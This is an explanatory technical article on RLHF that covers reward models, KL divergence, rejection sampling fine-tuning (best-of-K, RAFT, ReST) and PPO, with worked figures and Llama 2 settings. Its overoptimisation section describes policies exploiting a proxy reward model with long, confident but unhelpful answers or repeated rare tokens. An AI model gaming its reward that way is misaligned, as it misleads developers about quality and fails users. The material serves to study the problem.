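# Combining rejection sampling fine-tuning with PPO in iterative rounds of RLHF

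## Background: how a model is trained from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a set of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where a good answer is hard to specify but fairly easy to recognise, such as replying helpfully to an open question. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that this network scores highly.

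Developers can use the scores to train the model in two ways. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, they draw several answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score and train the model to imitate it. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the model generates answers, and many small updates make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers can also run the two methods in sequence and repeat the cycle, with people judging the newest model's answers each time.

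### The language model as a policy

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt, which reinforcement learning calls a policy. The probability that policy π gives response y to prompt x is usually written π(y | x). Training changes the model's weights, which changes the distribution. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training.

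A model pretrained on web text learns to continue text, so it may not answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the standard way to train a model to answer. The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each response y given its prompt x, by minimising the average of −log π(y | x) over the examples. Only the response tokens count towards this loss, since the model doesn't need to learn to predict what users ask.

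The datasets for this step can be small. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step in training OpenAI's InstructGPT. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, stopped at 27,540 examples for Meta's dialogue model, Llama 2-Chat. They had compared 180 human-written responses with samples from the fine-tuned model and found that the samples were often as good, so they moved their annotation budget from writing responses to comparing them. SFT is also limited because it shows the model one response to copy and gives no information about which other responses would be worse.

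### From comparisons to a score

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks the better one. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to write a prompt, choose between two sampled responses, and grade the difference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine responses at once, which is efficient because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Such labels are noisy; the people who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

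A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward or score r(x, y). It usually starts as a copy of a language model, with a layer that outputs one number in place of the layer that predicts the next token. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. On that model the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

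P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The developer fits the reward model by making the observed choices as probable as possible, which gives this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator had picked the other response, the difference would be −1.5 and the loss about 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69. Training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the reward model had assigned to the wrong outcome, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second.

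Now add 100 to every score for this prompt. The scores become 102.0 and 100.5, the difference is still 1.5, and the loss is still 0.20. In general

(r(x, chosen) + c) − (r(x, rejected) + c) = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

for any constant c, so the training data cannot determine c. The constant may even differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not establish that the first response is better, and a higher average from this month's reward model than from last month's does not establish that the policy has improved. Developers set the zero by hand. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human demonstrations averaged 0, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the average of the initial policy to 0. A single shift like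 this fixes the overall level and leaves any offsets between prompts where they were.

Doubling all the scores changes the loss. In the example, the difference grows from 1.5 to 3, and the predicted probability rises from 82% to 95%. The difference between two scores is the predicted log odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response, so a difference of 1.5 means odds of about 4.5 to 1.

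### How far a policy has moved, and how narrow it is

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, and a starting model that gives each with probability 0.5. After training, the policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over answers drawn from the new policy:

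0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, so averaging over the old policy's answers instead gives a different value for the same pair, 0.511. RLHF mostly uses the first direction, which averages over the new policy's answers and grows large when that policy often produces responses that were unlikely under the old one. The old policy here is the reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the SFT checkpoint. Real prompts have far too many possible responses to sum over, so implementations sample responses from the new policy and average the difference between the two log-probabilities, as Lambert explains.

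Entropy measures how spread out a single policy is, as the average of −ln π(y | x) over the policy's own answers. In the example, the starting model has an entropy of 0.693 nats and the trained model has 0.325. A policy that always answered A would have an entropy of zero. When entropy is low, repeated samples are nearly alike, so a method that keeps the best of several samples has few distinct answers to choose from.

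A policy's entropy and its KL divergence from the starting policy often change together, but not always. If a policy went from producing A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time to the reverse, its entropy would stay the same, while its KL divergence from the starting policy would be 1.76 nats.

### Overoptimisation

With a reward model, a developer can score millions of responses without asking people to judge each one. But the score only approximates human judgement, because the reward model learned from a limited number of noisy labels. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. People agree with each other at a similar rate, so the average accuracy is respectable. However, optimisation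 selects for high scores rather than sampling responses at random, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Gao and colleagues give a toy example in which the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above the mean then has an expected true quality only 1 point above it, and the other point is noise. Expected quality still rises with the score, but only half as fast.

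Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements their experiments needed, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies, with PPO and separately by choosing the best of many samples. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Simple noise cannot produce that fall, so the cause must be more systematic. It may look like Lambert's examples, which are long, confident-sounding answers that help nobody and repetitions of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

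Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score rises while true quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also gives a stricter definition, which covers only cases where quality falls. Overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy can score very well on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks true quality.

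More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues studied an idealised setting in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. They proved that the gain over the starting policy can grow no faster than the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence from the reference policy and roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the useful KL divergence by at most about 2.3 nats. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this form closely. The proof assumes that the developer picks the pairs in advance, with no information about which responses are good. Collecting comparisons in rounds breaks that assumption, because each new batch of pairs comes from a policy influenced by earlier comparisons.

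### One round

A round is one cycle of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and updating the policy. A round that uses both rejection sampling fine-tuning and PPO runs as follows.

1. Annotators compare responses sampled from the current policy, often alongside responses from an earlier version.
2. The developer trains a new reward model on the enlarged collection of pairs, old and new.
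3. The current policy generates K responses to each prompt in a training set. The reward model scores them, the developer keeps the highest-scoring one (this selection is best-of-K), and supervised fine-tuning on the winners produces a new checkpoint.
4. PPO starts from that checkpoint. The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and a penalty for KL divergence from the reference policy lowers the reward of responses that stray too far. An update shifts the policy towards what scored well, and the next batch comes from the updated policy.
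5. The checkpoint at the end of PPO becomes the current policy. The developer samples from it again, and its responses go to the annotators.

The comparisons have to be fresh because the policy's responses keep changing. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on kinds of response that its training pairs did not contain, and an improved policy produces such responses. They therefore gather new preferences using the latest model before each iteration of tuning.

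The two updates differ in how current their samples are. Rejection sampling draws all its responses from one frozen policy before any weights change. PPO keeps sampling from the current policy as it trains, so its data stay on-policy. Repeating rejection sampling in rounds narrows this difference, since each round samples from a newer model.

Rejection sampling and iterated RLHF both predate 2023. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that preference collection and PPO "can be iterated continuously", although most of their comparisons came from supervised models. Lambert traces rejection sampling to earlier systems such as WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing question-answerer, and an assistant from Anthropic. Touvron and colleagues documented the combined sequence for the later training of Llama 2-Chat, where they applied PPO to the rejection sampling checkpoint before sampling again. This sequence raises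 the questions of what PPO can still add to a policy that already imitates its own best samples, and how many rounds continue to improve the model. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), improvements began to level off after three rounds.

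## The rejection sampling step

Rejection sampling fine-tuning needs no training algorithm beyond SFT. The important choices are how to draw the samples and how to pick among them.

### The procedure

The developer starts with M prompts, most often from the SFT stage, though Lambert warns that reusing all of them can cause some overfitting. The policy generates K responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores all M × K responses. K is commonly between 10 and 30 but sometimes larger.

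If the policy always gave its most likely response, the K samples would be identical. The developer therefore samples at a temperature T, which controls how random each choice of token is. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2, and 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5. Common temperatures are between 0.7 and 1.0.

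Selection can work within each prompt or across all of them. Lambert illustrates both with scores for four responses to each of five prompts:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

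Best-per-prompt selection keeps the highest score in each row: 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Best-overall selection keeps the five highest scores in the whole table: 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The training set then has two examples from prompt 3 and none from prompt 5.

Leaving out a prompt that got no good response relies on comparing scores between prompts, but each prompt's scores have an arbitrary offset. If the reward model added 0.3 to all four scores for prompt 5, best-per-prompt selection would still pick the same five responses, but best-overall selection would now take two responses from prompt 5 and drop prompt 1.

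The developer then minimises the SFT loss on only the winning responses. Their scores don't affect this loss, so a response that won by 3 points counts as much as one that won by 0.01. Lambert notes that no developer has released clear settings for this fine-tuning.

### RAFT and ReST

Other groups published the same step under other names in 2023. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), short for "reward ranked fine-tuning", kept the highest-reward response to each prompt, partly because reward models are trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Each cycle sampled K responses to each of 2,048 prompts from the current model, then fine-tuned it on the selected responses for two epochs. The cycles repeated until the reward stopped rising. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after SFT, the best run raised the average reward on unseen prompts from 0.77 to 2.33.

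The samples need not come from the model being trained, and a weaker model can gain more from a stronger model's best samples than from its own. Dong and colleagues also trained a smaller model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, on the highest-reward samples from the LLaMA run. Its average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.74, compared with 0.21 when it trained on its own highest-reward samples.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2023) replaced best-of-K with a threshold. In a "Grow" step, the policy generates many outputs for each input. In an "Improve" step, the developer fine-tunes on every output that scores above the threshold. The developer then repeats the Improve step with a higher threshold, which leaves a smaller, higher-scoring set. Several Improve steps reuse one batch of samples, so the policy generates less often. Fine-tuning also includes the original training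 data to stop the policy from drifting too far. A threshold compares scores between prompts, so it has the same weakness as best-overall selection if the reward model's offsets vary from prompt to prompt.

The ReST experiments, on machine translation, also separate the effect of selection from the effect of extra training. A policy learns little from imitating a random choice of its own samples, and at a temperature of 1 the average update at the start of training is zero. On a German-to-English task, the supervised model had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Training on all the generated translations raised it only to 71.9. Four Improve steps with rising thresholds raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step followed by three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. Lambert recommends the same kind of control for best-of-K, in which a model is trained on randomly chosen samples. The reward-selected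 run should beat this control if the scores are informative.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies ReST and recasts it as expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. The first step weights the model's samples by how likely they are to earn a high reward, and the second fits the model to the weighted samples. If both steps are exact, a lower bound on the log-probability of high reward never falls from one cycle to the next.

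### Best-of-K without the training

Some authors also use "rejection sampling" for best-of-K sampling at answering time, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. *WebGPT* (2021) sampled 64 answers to a question and returned the one with the highest score. People preferred these answers to single answers from the same 175-billion-parameter model 68% of the time. This method requires K generations for every answer. Rejection sampling fine-tuning generates the K samples during training instead, so the trained policy can answer with a single sample.

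Developers can also fine-tune a model and then select the best of several samples from it. Gulcehre and colleagues found that selecting from fewer than 10 samples from their best fine-tuned translation model matched the reward of selecting from 200 samples from the supervised model.

Neither method is rejection sampling in the statistical sense, where each candidate is accepted with a probability set so that the accepted samples follow a chosen target distribution. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) applies the statistical method to language models. It accepts a response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the response's score, r_max is the highest score among the remaining candidates, and β controls how strict the test is. With β = 1, a response one point below the top has a 37% chance of acceptance. As β approaches zero, only the top response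 is accepted, and the method becomes best-of-K.

### What selection does to the distribution

For a given prompt, let F(y) be the probability that a fresh sample from the policy scores no higher than response y. This fractional rank is 0.5 for a median response and 0.99 for one that scores higher than 99% of samples. If no two responses have the same score and each response is very unlikely, as long responses usually are, the rank of a random sample is spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of scores.

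The best of K samples has a rank of at most u only if all K samples do, which happens with probability u^K. The derivative of u^K is K u^(K−1), while a single sample has a density of 1 at every rank. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its rank:

π_K(y | x) = π(y | x) × K F(y)^(K−1)

With K = 10, the best responses become 10 times as likely, and a median response becomes about 50 times less likely. The factor equals 1 at a rank of about 0.77, so responses in the top 23% gain probability and the rest lose it. No response becomes more than K times as likely, so at K = 10, an excellent answer that the policy gives once in 10,000 attempts is selected at most once in 1,000 prompts.

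The winner's expected rank is the average of u under the new density:

∫ u × K u^(K−1) du = K/(K+1), with u running from 0 to 1

The KL divergence from the original policy is the average of ln(K F^(K−1)) over winners, or ln K plus (K − 1) times the average of ln F. That last average is −1/K, which gives

KL = ln K − (K − 1)/K

For K = 10 this is 2.303 − 0.900 = 1.40 nats, and for K = 100 it is 4.605 − 0.990 = 3.62 nats. The last column below shows the expected gain in score over an average response if the scores for a prompt are normally distributed.

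| K | Expected rank of the winner | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 3.24 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. The formula overstates the divergence when the policy often repeats the same responses. For example, if a prompt has two equally likely answers, best-of-10 sampling selects the better one unless all ten samples are the worse one, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The true divergence is then 0.685 nats, about half of what the formula gives, and it cannot exceed ln 2 (0.693) for any K. In general, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2K(K − 1) times the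 probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at K = 10 is below 0.0002 nats. The formula therefore works well for long answers from a varied policy, but it overstates the change for short answers or a low-entropy policy.

These figures average over the new policy's responses. Averaging over the old policy's responses instead gives much larger figures. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the bound is then K − 1 − ln K, or 6.7 nats at K = 10 and 94.4 at K = 100. It is so large at K = 100 because best-of-100 almost never returns the old policy's ordinary responses.

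The procedure has no explicit KL penalty, but K plays a similar role. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) showed that, when responses are individually rare, the best-of-K distribution is exactly the policy that maximises the average of log F(y) minus 1/(K − 1) times the KL divergence from the original policy, where F(y) is the fraction of the original policy's responses that score no higher than y. The penalty weight is 1/9 for best-of-10 and shrinks as K grows. The logarithm is steep at low ranks and nearly flat near the top, so the selection does more to remove bad responses than to single out the very best. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring or stretching a reward model's positive scores would not change the responses selected.

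### How much there is to gain

K determines the best response's expected rank among the policy's possible responses, but the gain in score depends on how much the scores of its responses to the same prompt vary. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues drew up to 100 responses from Llama 2-Chat to each training prompt and plotted the highest and median scores, averaged over prompts, against the number of samples. The median stayed flat while the maximum kept rising. They interpreted the gap between them as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best response.

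The gain grows slowly as K increases. With normally distributed scores, going from 10 samples to 100 takes ten times as much generation and raises the gain by about 63%. Dong and colleagues showed that for bounded rewards, the gain can grow no faster than the square root of log K. Their trained models also improved slowly, with final rewards of 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33 at K = 8, 16 and 32. Human judges compared the K = 32 model with the K = 8 model on 100 prompts. They preferred the K = 32 model on 40 and the K = 8 model on 24, and called the rest ties, so the extra samples seem to have somewhat improved the quality of the responses as well as their scores.

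A higher sampling temperature makes samples more varied, which helps raise the maximum score, but it also makes the typical sample worse. Touvron and colleagues found that the best temperature changes during training. They plotted the maximum score among 1 to 100 samples at several temperatures, for both the model after SFT and a model after RLHF. For the RLHF model, the best temperature for 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3, above the usual range. This is probably because training had already made the policy's samples more alike, so restoring variety took a higher temperature. They concluded that a developer with a limited compute budget must readjust the temperature from one round to the next.

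The temperature with the best winners isn't necessarily the best one for training. Dong and colleagues measured the initial best-of-8 reward of their SFT model at three temperatures and then trained on the samples:

| Temperature | Best-of-K reward before training | Reward of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, K = 8 | 3.41 | 2.20 |
| 0.85, K = 8 | 2.91 | 2.18 |
| 1.0, K = 8 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
| 1.0, K = 32 | 3.43 | 2.29 |

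Among the runs with K = 8, the lowest temperature gave much better selected samples, but the trained models reached almost the same final reward. The model from the run at temperature 1.0 had the most varied output. Raising K to 32 at that temperature made up for the weaker samples and gave the highest final reward of the four runs. When the temperature was raised further, the model began to produce random symbols. The paper therefore recommends using the highest temperature at which the model still writes coherently, then drawing more samples to compensate.

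### Selecting twice

Suppose a developer applies best-of-10 to a policy, fine-tuning reproduces the winners' distribution perfectly, and the developer then applies best-of-10 again with the same reward model. Let u be a rank under the original policy. A sample from the second policy has an original rank of at most u with probability u^10. The best of ten such samples does so with probability

(u^10)^10 = u^100

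Two successive best-of-10 selections produce the best-of-100 distribution with 20 samples per prompt instead of 100. A third selection would produce the best-of-1,000 distribution with 30. Sessa and colleagues state the general rule that M repetitions of best-of-N are equivalent to a single best-of-N^M.

Each selection moves the policy 1.40 nats from the policy that generated the samples, but after two selections the policy is 3.62 nats from the original, more than the 2.81 nats that adding the two distances would give. Small steps that take little compute can therefore move a policy far from where it started, including into the region where the reward model's score stops tracking quality.

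Two rounds of rejection sampling with K = 10 amount to best-of-100 only if both rounds rank responses the same way. A new reward model will order some responses differently, so two full rounds of RLHF don't amount to best-of-100 under either reward model.

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Faster WIND* that the policy converges if the repetition continues, again assuming exact updates. Without any restraint, it converges to a policy that gives only top-scoring responses, so no other policy can beat it more than half the time, as judged by the reward model. They also analysed a version that, after each selection, blends the best-of-K policy with the current policy and the original reference policy. With suitable weights, this version converges to a compromise between winning comparisons and staying close to the reference.

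Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied how the gains run out. In their model the choice among K samples is soft, so a higher reward r only makes a sample more likely to win. They proved that each repetition raises the average of e^r by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where Var is the variance over the current model's samples and r* is the highest reward within its reach. The guaranteed gain is thus proportional to how much the samples still differ in reward. That variance shrinks to zero as the repetitions continue, and the model collapses onto the highest-scoring outputs it could produce at the start. Mixing in a fixed share of reference data at every repetition keeps the KL divergence bounded. This supports the choice in ReST to keep the original data, and it gives a reason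 to pool winners from earlier versions of a policy, as Meta later did.

### Where fine-tuning falls short

All of these results assume that the trained policy matches the best-of-K distribution exactly. In practice, fine-tuning uses only one sample from that distribution for each prompt, so the model has to learn from many prompts what the winning responses have in common.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analysed how large the resulting error can be. The score in their study is the model's own log-probability for a response, which makes the problem mathematically clean. Call a prompt a failure if the trained model gives the top-scoring response with probability no higher than 1 − δ. Up to constants and a confidence term, the share of failures is at most

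(log |Π|) / (δ n) + C / N*

Here n is the number of prompts and |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce, a measure of how flexible the model is. C is the average of 1/π(y* | x), where y* is the top-scoring response, and N* is K divided by log(2/δ). More prompts shrink the first term, and more samples per prompt shrink the second. If the top response turns up about once in 1,000 samples, C is about 1,000, and K must be well above that for the guarantee to be meaningful. Huang and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any method limited to sampling from the original model and scoring the samples needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to C, so a better way to imitate the top-scoring responses would not remove this requirement.

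The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the best-of-K distribution. It may not be able to, because it has to produce winning responses directly, without generating and comparing K drafts.

In Dong and colleagues' runs with K = 8 and a temperature of 1.0, training took 15 to 18 cycles to converge. Fifteen perfect repetitions of best-of-8 would equal a single selection from about 35 trillion samples, yet the trained model's reward was 2.14, below the 2.48 that one best-of-8 selection achieved before training. The comparison is rough because the final test used the same decoding setup for all models. Part of the explanation for the shortfall is that the cycles didn't revisit the same prompts intensively. Fifteen batches of 2,048 cover at most 30,720 of the 82,147 prompts, so most prompts never had a selection of their own, and the test prompts had none.

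The SFT loss itself may be another cause. Minimising it on winners is the same as minimising the KL divergence of the trained policy from the best-of-K distribution, averaged over the winners. For K = 10, this divergence is 1.40 nats before training and would be zero with perfect imitation. Because the average is over winners, the loss heavily penalises a model for missing some kind of winner, but only indirectly penalises the mediocre responses it still gives. A model that can't match the distribution exactly therefore tends to spread its probability too widely.

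Sessa and colleagues tested this on news summarisation with K = 8. They compared the SFT loss on winners, the reverse divergence, and an equal mixture of the two. The reverse divergence averages over the trained policy's own samples and needs a policy-gradient update. Training on winners alone produced lower-ranked summaries than either alternative. The mixture did as well as the reverse divergence on rank and came close to the best-of-K distribution by both measures.

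They then used the mixture to test the effect of repeating the imitation step. Policies that imitated a single best-of-K distribution, with K set to 4, 8 or 16, stopped improving early, and those with smaller K stopped sooner. Policies that imitated the best-of-2 or best-of-4 distribution of a recent copy of themselves, updated every 1,000 training steps, kept improving their reward throughout the experiment. At any given KL divergence from the starting model, the repeated and single versions had essentially the same reward.

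## The PPO step and what it learns that rejection sampling does not

PPO trains on every response the policy generates, including the bad ones that rejection sampling fine-tuning discards. It therefore requires an estimate of how good each response is compared with what the policy usually produces, and a way to keep the updates small.

### One iteration of PPO

A PPO run takes a few hundred iterations, each using four networks: the policy, the frozen reference policy, the reward model, and a value network that learns to predict rewards while the policy trains. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) lists holding up to four models in memory among PPO's main drawbacks.

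The policy first writes one response to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores each finished response, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

If a response has a log-probability of −80 under the policy and −95 under the reference policy, the log-ratio is 15, and a penalty weight β of 0.01 lowers the response's reward by 0.15. Since a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the program can apply each token's share of the penalty to that token's reward. It adds the reward model's score at the final token because the reward model only judges complete responses. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, explains that putting the penalty in the reward is practical because developers can then use a standard PPO package without changing it.

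A score of 2 is good if the policy usually scores 1 on that prompt and poor if it usually scores 3. The value network provides this comparison. It reads the prompt and the response so far, written s_t for the text before token t, and predicts the total reward still to come, V(s_t). The advantage of token t is the difference between what followed and what the value network predicted:

A_t = (total reward from token t to the end) − V(s_t)

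Best-of-K selection needs no value network because it only compares responses to the same prompt. PPO usually has only one response per prompt in a batch, so its value network also has to learn the reward's arbitrary offset for each prompt. Errors in the value estimates add noise to the policy updates.

Many implementations blend this advantage with the value network's predictions, using a setting called λ. Suppose a response has three tokens, the value network predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 before each of them, and the final reward is 1.0. Ignoring the KL penalty, λ = 1 gives the formula above and advantages of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. With λ = 0, each token's advantage is only the change in prediction that it caused, which gives 0.1, −0.4 and 0.8. The second token now counts as a mistake, although the response did well. The smaller λ assigns credit more precisely if the value network was right about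 that token, but it biases the update if the network was wrong. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, each smaller value gave a lower reward.

The program then splits the batch into mini-batches and takes a gradient step on each. After the first step, the policy is no longer quite the one that generated the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one:

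ρ_t = π(token t | s_t) / π_old(token t | s_t)

For each token, the update increases the smaller of two quantities:

min(ρ_t × A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_t)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token's old probability was 0.10. The token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. If updates for other tokens have lowered a positive-advantage token to 0.07, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the update can still raise it. Clipping only stops a token's own contribution to the gradient, so updates for other tokens can still move its probability past the limit.

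As Patel points out, PPO's clipped ratio compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with a model that stays fixed throughout. Clipping therefore restrains how far the policy moves in each iteration, while the penalty restrains its total distance from the fixed model.

Researchers disagree about whether clipping matters for language models. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that removing it slightly improved their results. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that a method using the ratio without clipping did worse than one using neither. They suggest that the few tokens with extreme ratios can destabilise training.

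### Llama 2's settings

Touvron and colleagues published most of the settings for Llama 2-Chat. Each iteration used a batch of 512, a clip threshold of 0.2, mini-batches of 64 and one gradient step per mini-batch, which makes eight steps. The runs lasted between 200 and 400 iterations, and an iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds on average. With one response per prompt, these figures give the following totals:

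| | 200 iterations | 400 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Responses generated and scored | 102,400 | 204,800 |
| Gradient steps | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Hours for the 70B model | 18.3 | 36.7 |

Best-of-10 selection would keep only 10,240 of the same 102,400 responses for training. PPO trains on all 102,400, but each gradient step is small. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the initial rate Meta used for SFT.

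Meta spread the model's weights across many machines to train quickly with large batches, but this made generation about 20 times slower. The engineers fixed this by copying the full weights to each machine before generation and freeing the memory afterwards.

The score came from the safety reward model if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit an unsafe response, or if that model scored the response below 0.15. Otherwise it came from the helpfulness reward model. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold caught 55% of unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

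The KL weight β was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. These values are small. The policy that exactly maximises the average penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores one unit higher, this ideal policy at β = 0.01 produces the higher-scoring one e^100 times as often. Meta had rescaled the scores, so one unit was roughly one standard deviation. A few hundred iterations at a low learning rate will not bring a policy close to that extreme. The short runs and Meta's use of held-out prompts to decide when to stop early therefore probably restrained Llama 2-Chat at least as much as the penalty did.

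### The two gradients side by side

Both methods adjust the weights using ∇ ln π(y | x), the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of response y. They differ in how much weight each response gets:

Rejection sampling: average over prompts of ∇ ln π(y_best | x)

Policy gradient: average over responses of (R(x, y) − b(x)) × ∇ ln π(y | x)

The baseline b(x) is an estimate of the policy's average reward on the prompt. PPO's value network plays this role, token by token. Suppose four responses to one prompt have rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 1. Their weights are then:

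| | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, average as baseline | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains only on the selected responses and never assigns a negative weight, which would make a response less likely. Patel lists this among the method's weaknesses. If the policy keeps making some error in the responses that the developer discards, the training data contain no direct signal against that error.

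Adding 10 to every reward changes the second row to 13, 11, 10 and 10, which would raise the probability of all four responses. The third row would stay the same. A baseline therefore matters a great deal in any single batch when the reward model's offsets are arbitrary.

Averaged over many fresh samples, however, a baseline changes nothing. The policy's probabilities for a prompt always sum to 1, so

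Σ π(y | x) × ∇ ln π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0, summing over all responses y

Any constant multiple of this sum is also zero, so subtracting the same baseline from every weight to reduce noise does not change the average gradient.

The same identity shows that fine-tuning on winners can also make bad responses less likely. Selection makes a response K F(y)^(K−1) times as likely, where F(y) is its fractional rank. On fresh samples, the average gradient from winners therefore equals a policy gradient over ordinary samples weighted by K F(y)^(K−1), and subtracting 1 from each weight doesn't change the average. With K = 10, the best response then has a weight of 9 and a median response has a weight of −0.98. The first step therefore raises the probability of winners by lowering the probability of responses that usually lose.

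The methods differ on later steps, because rejection sampling keeps training on the same winning responses while the policy changes. Suppose those responses tend to be long. Fine-tuning on them teaches the policy to write longer answers, and it may start to ramble in ways it rarely did before. The training set contains no rambling answers, so no update directly makes them less likely. Negative weights are most useful when applied to the current policy's mistakes. PPO would sample some of these rambling answers in its next batch, and if the reward model scored them poorly, the update would make them less likely.

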